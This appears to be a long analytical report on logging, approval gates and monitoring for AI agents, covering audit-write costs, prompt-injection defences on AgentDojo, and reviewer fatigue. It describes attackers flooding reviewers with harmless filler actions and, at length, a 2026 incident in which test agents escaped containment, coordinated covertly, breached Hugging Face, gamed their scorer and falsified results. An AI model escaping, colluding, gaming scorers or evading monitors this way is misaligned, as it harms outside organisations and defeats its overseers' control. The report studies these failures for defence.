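Suppose a disk cleanup needs 200 commands, each with 8 seconds of inference, 10 milliseconds of recording and a 1-second automatic check. These figures are illustrative, not measurements. The table leaves out execution time, which is the same in every case.

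| Who approves | Software time | Human wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The automatic check alone | 1,802 s | 0 s | 30 minutes |
| A person, who spends 30 s on every command | 1,802 s | 6,000 s | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| A person, for 4 commands that wait 10 minutes each | 1,802 s | 2,400 s | 1 hour 10 minutes |

Recording accounts for 2 of the 1,802 seconds. An approved command may need six entries, as the deletion of B-17 did in the example log, but six durable writes per command would take only 12 seconds in total.

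The last two cases also differ in how much of the administrator's attention they take. Reviewing every command takes 100 minutes, and she can do little else in that time because a new request arrives nine seconds after she answers the previous one. In the third case, the run is stopped for forty minutes, but she may spend only two of them reviewing, at 30 seconds for each of the four commands, and be busy elsewhere for the rest.

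An orchestrator that can do other work while a command waits would finish sooner than the formula predicts. A LogAct agent cannot work on anything else during the wait, because it has only one unfinished command at a time.

### What LogAct and other automatic checks cost

Balakrishnan and colleagues measured how much data was logged during a small task, in which an agent wrote, compiled and ran a C program. The log grew by about 2.6 KB a second and reached 80 KB in 30 seconds. About 70 KB of that was fixed instructions that the model receives at the start, so a longer task should produce less per second. Even at 2.6 KB a second, an agent working for 24 hours would log only about 225 MB.

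Inference took most of the time. Voting took the second most, but far less than inference, and deciding was too quick to show up in the chart. This was still true when the log was in a remote database spread over several locations. A task with a long calculation would spend more of its time on execution, but recording would still take a small share of the total.

The voters added more overhead when there were attacks to stop. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. They used the voters to protect a 2024 model and also ran a newer model without protection.

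| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model, no defense | 48.2% | 81.4% | 6.7 s |
| 2024 model, rule-based voter | 1.4% | 49.5% | 10.6 s |
| 2024 model, rule-based and model-based voters | 1.4% | 78.4% | 12.2 s |
| Newer model, no defense | 0% | 91.8% | 13.3 s |

The rules stopped almost every attack but also blocked a lot of useful work. The second voter, a language model that could overrule the rules, restored most of that work. Running both voters took 82% more time and used 13% more tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) than running with no defense. The extra token use was small because the system called the second voter only after the rules had rejected a command. In the attacks that still succeeded, the agent only had to give a certain answer, so there was no command to vote on.

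The fall from 48.2% to 1.4% is probably close to a best case. Balakrishnan and colleagues had a language model write the rules after looking at the 2024 model's runs, so the rules were made for the attacks they then faced. No attacks succeeded against the newer model, so on this benchmark the voters could only have slowed it down. But that model came out after AgentDojo, and its developers may have trained it on similar attacks. The benchmark also covers only planted instructions, so it doesn't measure how often voters would catch an honest mistake, such as choosing B-17 because its name looks old.

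A more elaborate check can use several models. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, send each proposed change to two, four or seven validators, depending on its risk. In one of their motivating examples, which resembles the case of B-17, an agent that has to free disk space finds a folder called "/backups/active/" and takes "active" to mean that backups are still being written there. It deletes the folder, which held the only usable restore points.

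The median check took 1.45 seconds with two validators and 4.12 seconds with seven. Token use rose much faster, from 8,100 to 82,700 per change, because the validators work in parallel but each has to read the case. If all 200 commands in the cleanup went to seven validators, the checks would take about 14 minutes and use about 16.5 million tokens. He and Yu assume, but did not measure, a median wait of 12 minutes for one human review. If that is roughly right, checking all 200 commands takes little longer than waiting for one human review.

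In tests by He and Yu, unsafe approvals fell from 18.5%, when the proposing agent checked itself, to 0.3%. The variety of validators mattered more than their number. When every validator used the same model, 21.0% of unsafe changes got through. The researchers generated the test cases from templates and labelled them using their own rules, so the 0.3% rate may not hold for real changes.

A detailed record can also save time. Balakrishnan and colleagues had six agents add type annotations to a large Python codebase. In one version, an extra agent regularly read the others' logs and sent them useful information. With this extra agent, the group finished 17% more files in the same period and used 41% fewer tokens, mainly because agents no longer solved the same setup problems separately or worked on the same files. This result comes from one task, and agents with unrelated jobs would have less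 to gain.

### Faster writing and what a crash can lose

Developers who still find ten milliseconds too long can let commands run before their entries reach the disk. The main choices are these:

| Way of writing | When the command may run | What a crash can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | After its own entry is on disk | No entry for a command that ran, if the disk survives |
| Batched, with waiting | After a shared write that includes its entry | The same as synchronous |
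| Asynchronous | At once, with the entry written shortly afterwards | The entries from the last fraction of a second |
| Batched, without waiting | At once, with entries sent in groups | Everything still in memory, perhaps many seconds of entries |

Databases offer the first three. In *Commit Delay*, a PostgreSQL mailing list discussion, one contributor recommends that users who want faster writes without risking data loss use batching with waiting. Several programs share one write to disk, so each waits slightly longer but the disk does less work. This suits a company where hundreds of agents use one log, but it doesn't help a single orchestrator that issues one command at a time, because there is nothing to group.

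With asynchronous writing, PostgreSQL reports a transaction as committed before its log record is on disk. A background process writes the records at regular intervals. Crunchy Data's *Asynchronous Commit* puts the maximum delay at three times that interval, and postgresqlco.nf lists the default interval as 200 milliseconds. With the default setting, a crash can therefore lose up to about 0.6 seconds of transactions.

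This is often acceptable for a database, because the log record and the change disappear together. PostgreSQL's documentation explains that the data after such a crash is the same as if the lost transactions had been cleanly aborted. But if an orchestrator loses the log entry for B-17 after the storage service has deleted it, B-17 stays deleted and the log, though still consistent, has no record of who allowed the deletion.

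Batching entries without waiting for them to be saved can lose much more. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, can send its audit log to an outside service this way. According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, the system holds a batch for up to 30 seconds by default. It can keep up to 10,000 events in memory and drops any beyond that. In the illustrative cleanup, with a command about every nine seconds, a crash could lose the entries for three or four commands.

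Kubernetes also offers a "blocking" mode, which waits for the audit system to process each event, and a "blocking-strict" mode, in which a request fails if Kubernetes cannot log its arrival. Only the strict mode comes close to the audit-first rule. Despite its name, plain blocking mode only delays a request when the audit write fails, so a deletion could still go through without an audit entry.

The time that asynchronous writing saves depends on how fast commands arrive. For the 200-command cleanup, it saves about two seconds in half an hour, too little to justify risking an unrecorded deletion. But a program that needs 1,000 separate entries a second cannot wait ten milliseconds for each, since that allows only 100 a second. It has to group its writes, use several logs or accept losing some entries. A sensible compromise might be to record directory listings asynchronously and wait for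 the disk write before running any command that changes something.

### When the log is unavailable

A system that *fails closed* stops issuing commands when it cannot write to its log. If the log is available 99.9% of the time, the yearly halt is

0.001 × 8,760 hours = 8.76 hours.

A system that fails open would keep working through those nine hours. At the pace of the illustrative cleanup, it would run about 3,500 commands without a record.

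Each additional part the system depends on adds to the time it spends halted. If the log, the automatic check and the approval service are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all three are available together about 99.7% of the time, so the system halts for about 26 hours a year. The effect depends on how the halts are spread. Short gaps totalling nine hours over a year would barely delay a disk cleanup, but a single nine-hour gap could leave a full disk untouched overnight.

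Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing passwords and keys, fails closed, meaning it answers no requests when none of its audit logs can record them. HashiCorp's *Audit devices* defends this by saying that ignoring a failed log "opens an avenue for attack". If Vault kept answering requests, an intruder who broke the logs could act without leaving a trace. Because it fails closed, the intruder can only halt the system, which is usually the lesser harm.

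A second log reduces downtime, but only if the system can detect when a log has failed. If either of two independent logs is enough, and each is available 99.9% of the time, both should be down at once for only about half a minute a year. Vault carries on with one log if the other returns an error. But a write may also hang, for example because of a network fault, and HashiCorp warns that every request then hangs too, even though the other log is working. An orchestrator with two logs therefore needs a time limit on each write, so that it can treat a log that doesn't respond as failed.

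HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* lists a full disk as a common reason why a log file blocks. The administrator cannot fix this by switching Vault to a different log, because Vault would have to record that request first. She has to free or add storage outside Vault. If an orchestrator kept its log on the disk it was cleaning and that disk filled up, it could not record the command to free space, and so could not run it. A separate log disk can also fill up, so somebody needs a way to clear it without going through the orchestrator, and that emergency access should leave its own record elsewhere.

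### How escalating more can catch less

The formula treats human attention as slow but unlimited. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that each request also makes the reviewer less reliable on the next. If so, an automatic check that sends her every request may let more dangerous ones through than a check that sends her fewer.

Turan, an independent researcher, models a reviewer who catches every dangerous action among the first *C* requests and then tires. The chance that she catches a dangerous action at request number ℓ is

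r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

With *C* = 25, she is perfectly reliable up to the 25th request. Her reliability then drops by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

He combined this model with risk scores for 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Simple rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the rest. The system allowed any action that scored below a threshold and sent the others to the simulated reviewer. He then varied the threshold.

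| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share to escalate | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An intermediate threshold for sending actions to the reviewer is safest. The automatic check allows dangerous actions itself if the threshold is too high, but lowering it too far gives the reviewer so many requests that they start approving dangerous actions too.

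The shares of 64% and 72% should not guide a real deployment. In Turan's set, 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or should have been blocked, so a good check would have to escalate most of the set. An administrator's ordinary day has far fewer such actions. The next table applies Turan's formula to a case where 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous and the reviewer tires after 25 requests. The second column contains invented values for how well an automatic check would choose which commands to escalate. The table also assumes that the dangerous commands are spread evenly among those the reviewer sees.

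| Commands escalated | Dangerous ones among them | Her average reliability | Dangerous ones caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 100% | 6.0 |
| 50 | 8 | 87% | 7.0 |
| 200 | 9 | 38% | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 24% | 2.4 |

The operator catches almost three times as many dangerous commands when 50 are escalated as when all 1,000 are, even though the automatic check has already let two dangerous ones through. At 30 seconds per command, her review takes 25 minutes instead of more than eight hours.

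This depends on how well the check chooses which commands to escalate. It does better than full escalation only if its 50 commands include at least three of the ten dangerous ones. A random selection of 50 would include at least one only about 40% of the time. Turan's own check was weak on his difficult cases, where it had to escalate nearly all the safe actions to avoid allowing any dangerous ones.

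The reviewer in the model also catches a far larger share of dangerous commands than the people in Anthropic's experiment, who caught about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, reviewers would catch 1.4 of the ten dangerous commands if 50 commands were escalated, and about 0.6 if all of them were. Escalating fewer commands still helps, but most of the dangerous ones get through either way.

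Turan says that the result follows from his assumption about fatigue and that he has not tested it on people. The model also leaves out recovery, so sleep or a change of reviewer makes no difference unless someone resets the count. If forty fresh reviewers each took 25 of the 1,000 commands, they would catch all ten under the formula. Real reviewers would not be perfect, but a company can add reviewers as well as limit what they review.

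It is also uncertain which commands are dangerous. One person labelled the 125 actions. Three language models playing different kinds of reviewer then agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The "pragmatic" reviewer rated 87 of the actions safe, while the "cautious" one rated only 45 safe. Two administrators might disagree about whether moving B-17 to slower storage should require a request.

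If fatigue works roughly as Turan assumes, an attacker could exploit it, for example with hidden instructions that make the orchestrator propose 50 harmless deletions before it proposes B-17. In his simulation, a system that escalated 88% of routine actions let the harmful action through 40% of the time after 50 such fillers. A system that escalated 26% stopped it every time until the attacker used about 100 fillers. Its protection then weakened too, and by about 250 fillers it was no better than the first system.

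### What renewed authorization takes away

Flores Montano's design requires renewed authorization between consequential actions, not just approval for dangerous commands. If all 200 commands in the cleanup counted as consequential and each waited ten minutes for approval, the waits alone would total more than 33 hours. The orchestrator would also do nothing overnight while the administrator slept.

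Few deployments would class a directory listing as consequential, so the real loss is smaller. But it still affects the work that makes an agent useful, where each step depends on the result of the last. If an agent finds an error after a consequential step, it cannot take another such step to correct the error until someone approves it.

Pausing between steps can also be dangerous. Suppose the orchestrator has to stop a database, move its files to a larger disk and start it again. If each step needs its own approval and each approval takes ten minutes, the database is down for an extra twenty minutes. It would be safer for the administrator to approve all three steps together, along with what to do if the second one fails.

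In return, the rule limits the damage from a single bad decision. An orchestrator that wrongly concludes that old backups are useless can lose B-17, but it cannot go on to B-16 and B-15 while the administrator is away. The following methods are meant to keep most of this protection with fewer interruptions.

### Batches, plans and preset limits

The simplest way to reduce approval time is to review related commands together. Suppose an administrator takes 10 minutes to get to a request and 30 seconds to review it, and the orchestrator requests approval to delete twenty backup sets. Handling these as separate requests, one after another, takes 210 minutes. Putting them in a single list reduces this to 20 minutes, 10 spent waiting and 10 reading.

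Batching reduces waiting, but the operator still has to consider each set. If she approves the whole list after 30 seconds, she has not reviewed it properly. The screen should therefore let her refuse B-17 and approve the other nineteen. Batching also requires the orchestrator to choose all twenty commands in advance, which it may not be able to do if each choice depends on how much space the previous command freed.

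In that case, the administrator can approve a plan. She might allow the orchestrator to move up to twenty backup sets older than ninety days to slower storage until 18:00, but not to delete anything. Claude Code users reject plans much more often than single prompts, which suggests that people take plans more seriously. A plan also shows the combined effect of its steps, for example that they would delete both copies of B-17.

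But approving a plan is less precise than approving one exact command. When the administrator approves the plan, nobody knows which sets the orchestrator will choose or what state they will be in. Her approval protects B-17 only if ordinary software can compare each later command with the plan and stop those that go beyond it. A plan as vague as "Tidy up the backups sensibly" would leave that comparison to another language model.

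The execution contracts that He and Yu use are a more exact form of plan. Each specifies the resources an agent may change, the permitted operation and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. Validators approve the contract in their design, but a person could also do so. Their sample contract lets an agent remove files older than 30 days from a folder of historical backups, as long as the database stays online and at least one backup volume exists.

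Such plans are hard to write, as the second condition shows. It counts storage volumes, not usable backups, so an empty volume would satisfy it. For B-17, it should require a second copy that passes its checksum.

An agent can work within preset limits without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) introduced sandboxing, which sets such limits for Claude Code. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The same reduction in the cleanup with 200 reviews would leave 32 and cut review time from 100 minutes to 16. The 84% figure does not measure how many harmful actions the limits stopped.

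InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic now bases agent safety on fixed limits on files, network access and execution, rather than on prompts or the model's behavior alone. The company also revised its designs after failures involving network routes that its limits had allowed. Such limits don't prevent an agent from misusing the access it has. For example, an orchestrator allowed to delete anything in the backup area can delete B-17 as easily as the oldest temporary file.

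A better limit for this case would be a credential that can list and move backup sets but not delete them. The orchestrator could then work all night without asking, and the administrator would decide on the proposed deletions in one batch in the morning. But someone has to foresee what the work will need. If slower storage is also full, the orchestrator has to stop, even if the next step is obvious.

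Users who have no good way to reduce interruptions find worse ways to do it. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule to let shell commands run without a prompt. By its count, 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A strict approval gate may therefore give less protection than a looser one if users respond by writing rules that permanently bypass it.

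### What the productivity figure shows

Anthropic also reports that, among companies on its Team and Enterprise plans that adopted auto mode, users of the mode "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, or sets of code changes submitted for review). It attributes the increase to fewer interruptions and longer runs.

This is plausible, but the announcement gives no method and doesn't specify whether the comparison is with the same people before they switched or with colleagues who kept manual approval. Auto mode was still optional for these customers, so those who chose it may have been keener users who were already producing more. Their work may also have been better suited to long unattended runs.

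A count of pull requests also doesn't measure useful work. Developers might split the same changes into more requests, or submit more that their colleagues later reject. Every extra request also needs a reviewer, so some of the attention saved on prompts may be spent on review instead. That could be worthwhile, because a reviewer can judge a finished change as a whole. But code review can't prevent an action such as deleting B-17, which takes effect before the review happens.

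Even taken at face value, a 25% gain in output means that each pull request takes only 20% less time, whereas removing a 30-second review from every command would shorten the illustrative run by 77%. Most users probably lost much less time to prompts than that, because they answered quickly or had already switched many prompts off, and because developers also do work that no prompt interrupts. The 25% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how much careful approval would slow work down. That would require a trial that randomly assigned people to manual approval or auto mode and measured the harm done as well as the work finished.

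## What the records showed in the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

An alert helps only if the person who receives it acts on it, and an incident at OpenAI shows in unusual detail how this can fail. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and, between July 11 and 13, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's systems had recorded most of what the agents did, including their reasoning, but OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until July 20.

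### From the first signs to containment

In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, with CrowdStrike, a security company, among the outside advisers who helped to validate its main findings. The report gives enough detail to trace who knew what at each stage (times are in UTC):

| Date | What the records contained | Who saw it | Who could have stopped the runs | What they did |
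|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Messages between agents that should have been working separately, and forbidden internet access | An internal team, at about this time | OpenAI does not say | OpenAI reports no stop |
| June 27 | Agents scanning the internal network and using an improvised message board | Incident responders, after an automatic alert | The on-call response staff | Advised that the run did not need to stop |
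| July 5 | An outage, and signs that agents had gained administrator access to a shared service | Incident responders, after another alert | The response team | Took the service offline and withdrew the agents' credentials, but tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | The agents' messages and transcripts, which covered the attack itself | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as its report shows | OpenAI, if it had known | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13 |
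| July 19 | Unusual requests for access inside OpenAI's research systems | Incident responders, after an alert at 12:03 | The response team | Began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| July 20 | The same stolen credentials in both companies' records | Both companies | OpenAI | Blocked the test completely and informed Hugging Face |

The most valuable signs may have been those from May. The agents posted their first message on May 12, and the model behind most of the July attack was trained while the message board was in use. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of unauthorized cooperation, and that the more serious forms became much more common as training went on. Stopping in May could therefore have interrupted what the model was learning as well as what a few agents were doing.

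On June 27 the automatic alert worked, and the responders traced it to the right test and found the message board. The on-call staff then let the run continue. OpenAI does not explain why. They may have done so because scanning a network looks like normal work for an agent in a hacking test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticizes the company for publishing essentially none of its employees' reasoning and almost none of the models' own words. Without the employees' reasoning, outsiders cannot tell whether the staff misread the evidence, lacked the authority to stop an expensive run, or weighed the risk and got it wrong.

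Stopping that one run would not necessarily have prevented the attack, which came from runs OpenAI launched from July 7 onward. But it might have led someone to look harder at the message board before those runs began. An internal team had seen the board in May, and the on-call staff had seen it in June. Yet when responders repaired the damaged service on July 5 and 6, the incident response leaders still did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. By just after midnight on July 8, agents had reached the internet again.

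The company had the evidence, but it did not reach the people who could have halted the whole series of tests. An audit record could have informed them only if the June 27 entry had included the decision, who made it and why, and if the staff who restarted the tests on July 7 had read the entry.

The transcripts also contained a warning sign that required no security expertise to recognize. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. An operator could have used this to set a simple limit, such as ending any long run on a task that no model had ever solved. Little would have been lost, since such runs had produced no correct answers, though the limit would also have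 ruled out finding the first one.

### The monitoring that was missing

OpenAI had deliberately switched off several safeguards. It disabled the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests from customers because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents also ran without the instructions that customers' versions receive, and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands before they run. Auto-review was the safeguard most like an approval gate. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested.

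OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' reasoning for signs of deception or unauthorized action, but it had used them mainly for internal coding work. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company has acknowledged that these monitors were not running during the hacking tests. The alerts it received came from tools that monitor networks, accounts and services.

The need to measure a model's full ability justifies switching off safeguards that block its actions. It is a much weaker reason to go without monitors that only alert staff, because an alert doesn't change what the model can do. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it now runs such monitors during tests.

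In August, OpenAI claimed that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. The company later replayed the recorded behavior through its current monitors. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the replay produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach.

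This is OpenAI's own retrospective judgment, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared. OpenAI also expanded the monitoring after it knew what the agents had done, so the replay tests the system on the case that prompted the changes. It is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle new behavior.

It is also unclear which escape the "more than 30 hours" is measured from. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents first reached the internet after the July repairs at 00:06 on July 8, and the first confirmed leak of internal Hugging Face data came at 04:38 on July 11, more than 76 hours later. That is much longer than 30 hours, so the company may be counting from a second escape late on July 9.

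A bigger problem is that the claim concerns a page, and the company also has to stop the agents. Thirty hours would have been plenty of time to stop them, but the June 27 alert came two weeks before the breach, and the people who investigated it let the run continue.

### What outsiders could reconstruct

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of the incident. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They could question OpenAI's researchers and request data, but they could not search its systems themselves.

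OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. A sample chosen this way is useful for studying the attack but can't show how many agents took part or what the others were doing. After METR pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators eventually reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

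The larger set changed their understanding of the events. For instance, they had thought one recurring name referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it belonged to an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

METR also checked how complete the new data was by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. However, most transcripts were missing a small part of what the agent had done, and METR believes it had slightly more than 90% of the agents' actions on the board. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions.

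This is a good test of whether two records agree, but both came from OpenAI. Hugging Face's records were independent. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

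Neither company could easily have established the connection alone, because Hugging Face had evidence of an attack but not of the reasoning behind it, and OpenAI had a record of that reasoning but had not looked for it. Combining their evidence is much like comparing the orchestrator's log with the storage service's list of deletions to find out what happened to B-17.

OpenAI describes the attack as the agents' attempt to cheat by finding or stealing solutions to their tasks. METR concludes from the transcripts that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. An agent's stated reasons don't prove what caused its behavior, but METR's reading is fairly convincing because hundreds of agents discussed the same plans and then acted on them.

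METR's investigation has limits of its own:

- **Scope.** OpenAI and METR agreed to leave out the events in training since May, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response. METR therefore cannot confirm OpenAI's account of what its staff did on June 27.
- **Independence.** METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth about $400,000, and could remove confidential information from the text. METR states that it has noted any important removals. It also admits that the wish to keep companies willing to invite investigators affected some of its judgment calls, though it stands by its conclusions.
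- **Reliance on AI.** The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR didn't catch them lying but is not confident that it would have.

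The last of these will probably affect other companies too. A record this large is useful only if programs can read it, and the programs best able to read it may share the faults under investigation. Using a model from a different developer for part of the analysis would be an obvious precaution.

### Tampering and custody

Some agents tried to falsify the record of their own actions. METR found a clear interest in doing so in at least 20% of its transcripts, and at least 96 transcripts (about 7%) contained false results. All the false results it found were small, obvious tests. The agents' reasoning suggests they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not human investigators, but a false entry can mislead investigators too.

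OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scoring programs and monitors ultimately receive, but METR reports altered results in the actual transcripts that OpenAI gave it. Both could be right if the monitors use a separate record, but neither report settles the question. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to check its claims.

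By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to the systems that held the message board. On July 20, OpenAI made the copy that METR used. METR saw no successful deletion of messages and considers significant alteration unlikely, but can't rule it out. An earlier copy, stored where the agents couldn't access it, would have been better evidence.

### From an alert to a duty to pause

OpenAI had already shown that it could withdraw a model when people noticed a problem. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on July 20, describes a model trained for long-running tasks that a limited number of employees had been using. They encountered new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used what it had learned to build new tests. Employees were using that model directly, whereas in the hacking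 tests thousands of agents worked with nobody following them.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced a stricter rule for its tests and training. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a concern. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot then show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

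Under the new rule, staff who are unsure have to pause a run, whereas on June 27 the run would continue unless someone decided to stop it. The rule still depends on someone answering the page. In August, OpenAI was still building a system to end tests automatically if nobody answered, along with tools for stopping every run of a particular kind at once.

On July 19, the rule could have paused the runs before agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. The alert came at 12:03, the agents read the secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the runs more than five and a half hours after the alert. If the alert had taken 30 minutes to reach staff and they had used their full 30 minutes to decide, the pause would have begun by 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the agents read the secrets. It's uncertain whether the alert would have counted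 as serious enough, because at first it only concerned unusual account activity.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 18, set out the wider program. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the pause requirement applied to all tests and reinforcement learning (training by reward) involving tools on models at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI also halted this kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It estimated that monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

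By late October the monitoring had several layers. Diario TI describes probes that use little compute to look for suspicious patterns inside the model and are set to accept many false alarms. A second model reviews the flagged activity, and if necessary an investigating agent reads the full history. In sensitive cases, another automatic investigation compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. These layers should reduce the number of false alarms that reach staff, who might otherwise become as careless as the tired reviewers in earlier experiments. Because the probes may miss new kinds of bad behavior, OpenAI also sends the second model a random 5% of the activity they don't flag.

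### Whether the new measures work

The first real test that OpenAI has described came in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This was much faster than in July, when agents had internet access for days before anyone at OpenAI responded.

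The agents had escaped again despite the security upgrades, which *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) describes as insufficient. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch also failed. If so, the person who received the fast alert had no reliable stop control. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on October 1.

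We also can't tell from one detected escape how many the monitors miss. In The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood report that the system in use up to July 21 had a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. They have not verified OpenAI's repairs. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company tests its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current activity. The most useful results for outsiders would be the share of planted violations that lead to a pause and how long it takes for the pause to happen.

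Even with better monitoring of current runs, older incidents still have to be found. OpenAI has been reviewing its logs of agent activity back to January 2026. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports the Australian government's statement that OpenAI took 84 days to notify it of a breach of the national health-care system. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the known escapes before September all belonged to the same group of tests in May and June. The logs can help check that claim, but outside organizations won't learn about a breach unless their own records reveal it or somebody reads the relevant log entries and tells them.

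OpenAI has since reduced its reliance on catching agents in time. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that frontier models should train without live internet access, and that the company's own models regularly test the training environment by trying to break out of it. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. These reviews resemble approval gates, but each covers a whole stage of a model's development rather than a single command.

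Monitoring may also become harder as models improve. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, its newer Astra model is better than the previous one at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Records that the model doesn't write, such as network logs and the receiving service's list of requests, should therefore become more important for deciding when to stop a run.

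## What laws and standards require

OpenAI chose the 30-minute deadline for pausing a suspicious run and is free to change it. The law is less exact. The European Union's AI Act will require some systems to log events automatically and to let people override and stop them, but it does not require a log entry before each command. US government security controls include most parts of an audit-first design, but largely as options. US securities law requires checks before each order, but software rather than a person carries them out.

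### Which systems the AI Act covers

The Act's logging and oversight duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, and the law firm Arthur Cox lists the uses in Annex III as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. A system can also be high-risk because it forms part of a product covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device (Annex I).

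The duties were to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

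An orchestrator that clears an ordinary company's disks probably has none of these duties. The most likely exception is one used in critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the critical infrastructure entry covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under the Omnibus, a system used solely for non-safety purposes such as automation or convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. If B-17 held the only copy of the settings a water company needs to restart its pumps safely, a regulator might argue that the orchestrator is a safety component, though its maker could reply that nobody intended it as one.

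Dividing the work among several agents may not avoid the duties. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026. Enzai, a software vendor, quotes them as applying the same classification to linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose. The guidelines were still a draft and came out before the Omnibus was final.

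A high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly. If one unit is sold in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption works well enough for products with a fixed design, but when a developer replaces an agent's model every few months, it is unclear whether a new model counts as a significant change.

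Robots and other machinery come under separate rules. The Omnibus requires the Commission to add matching requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, and that list creates no duty to log or approve anything.

### What the log must contain

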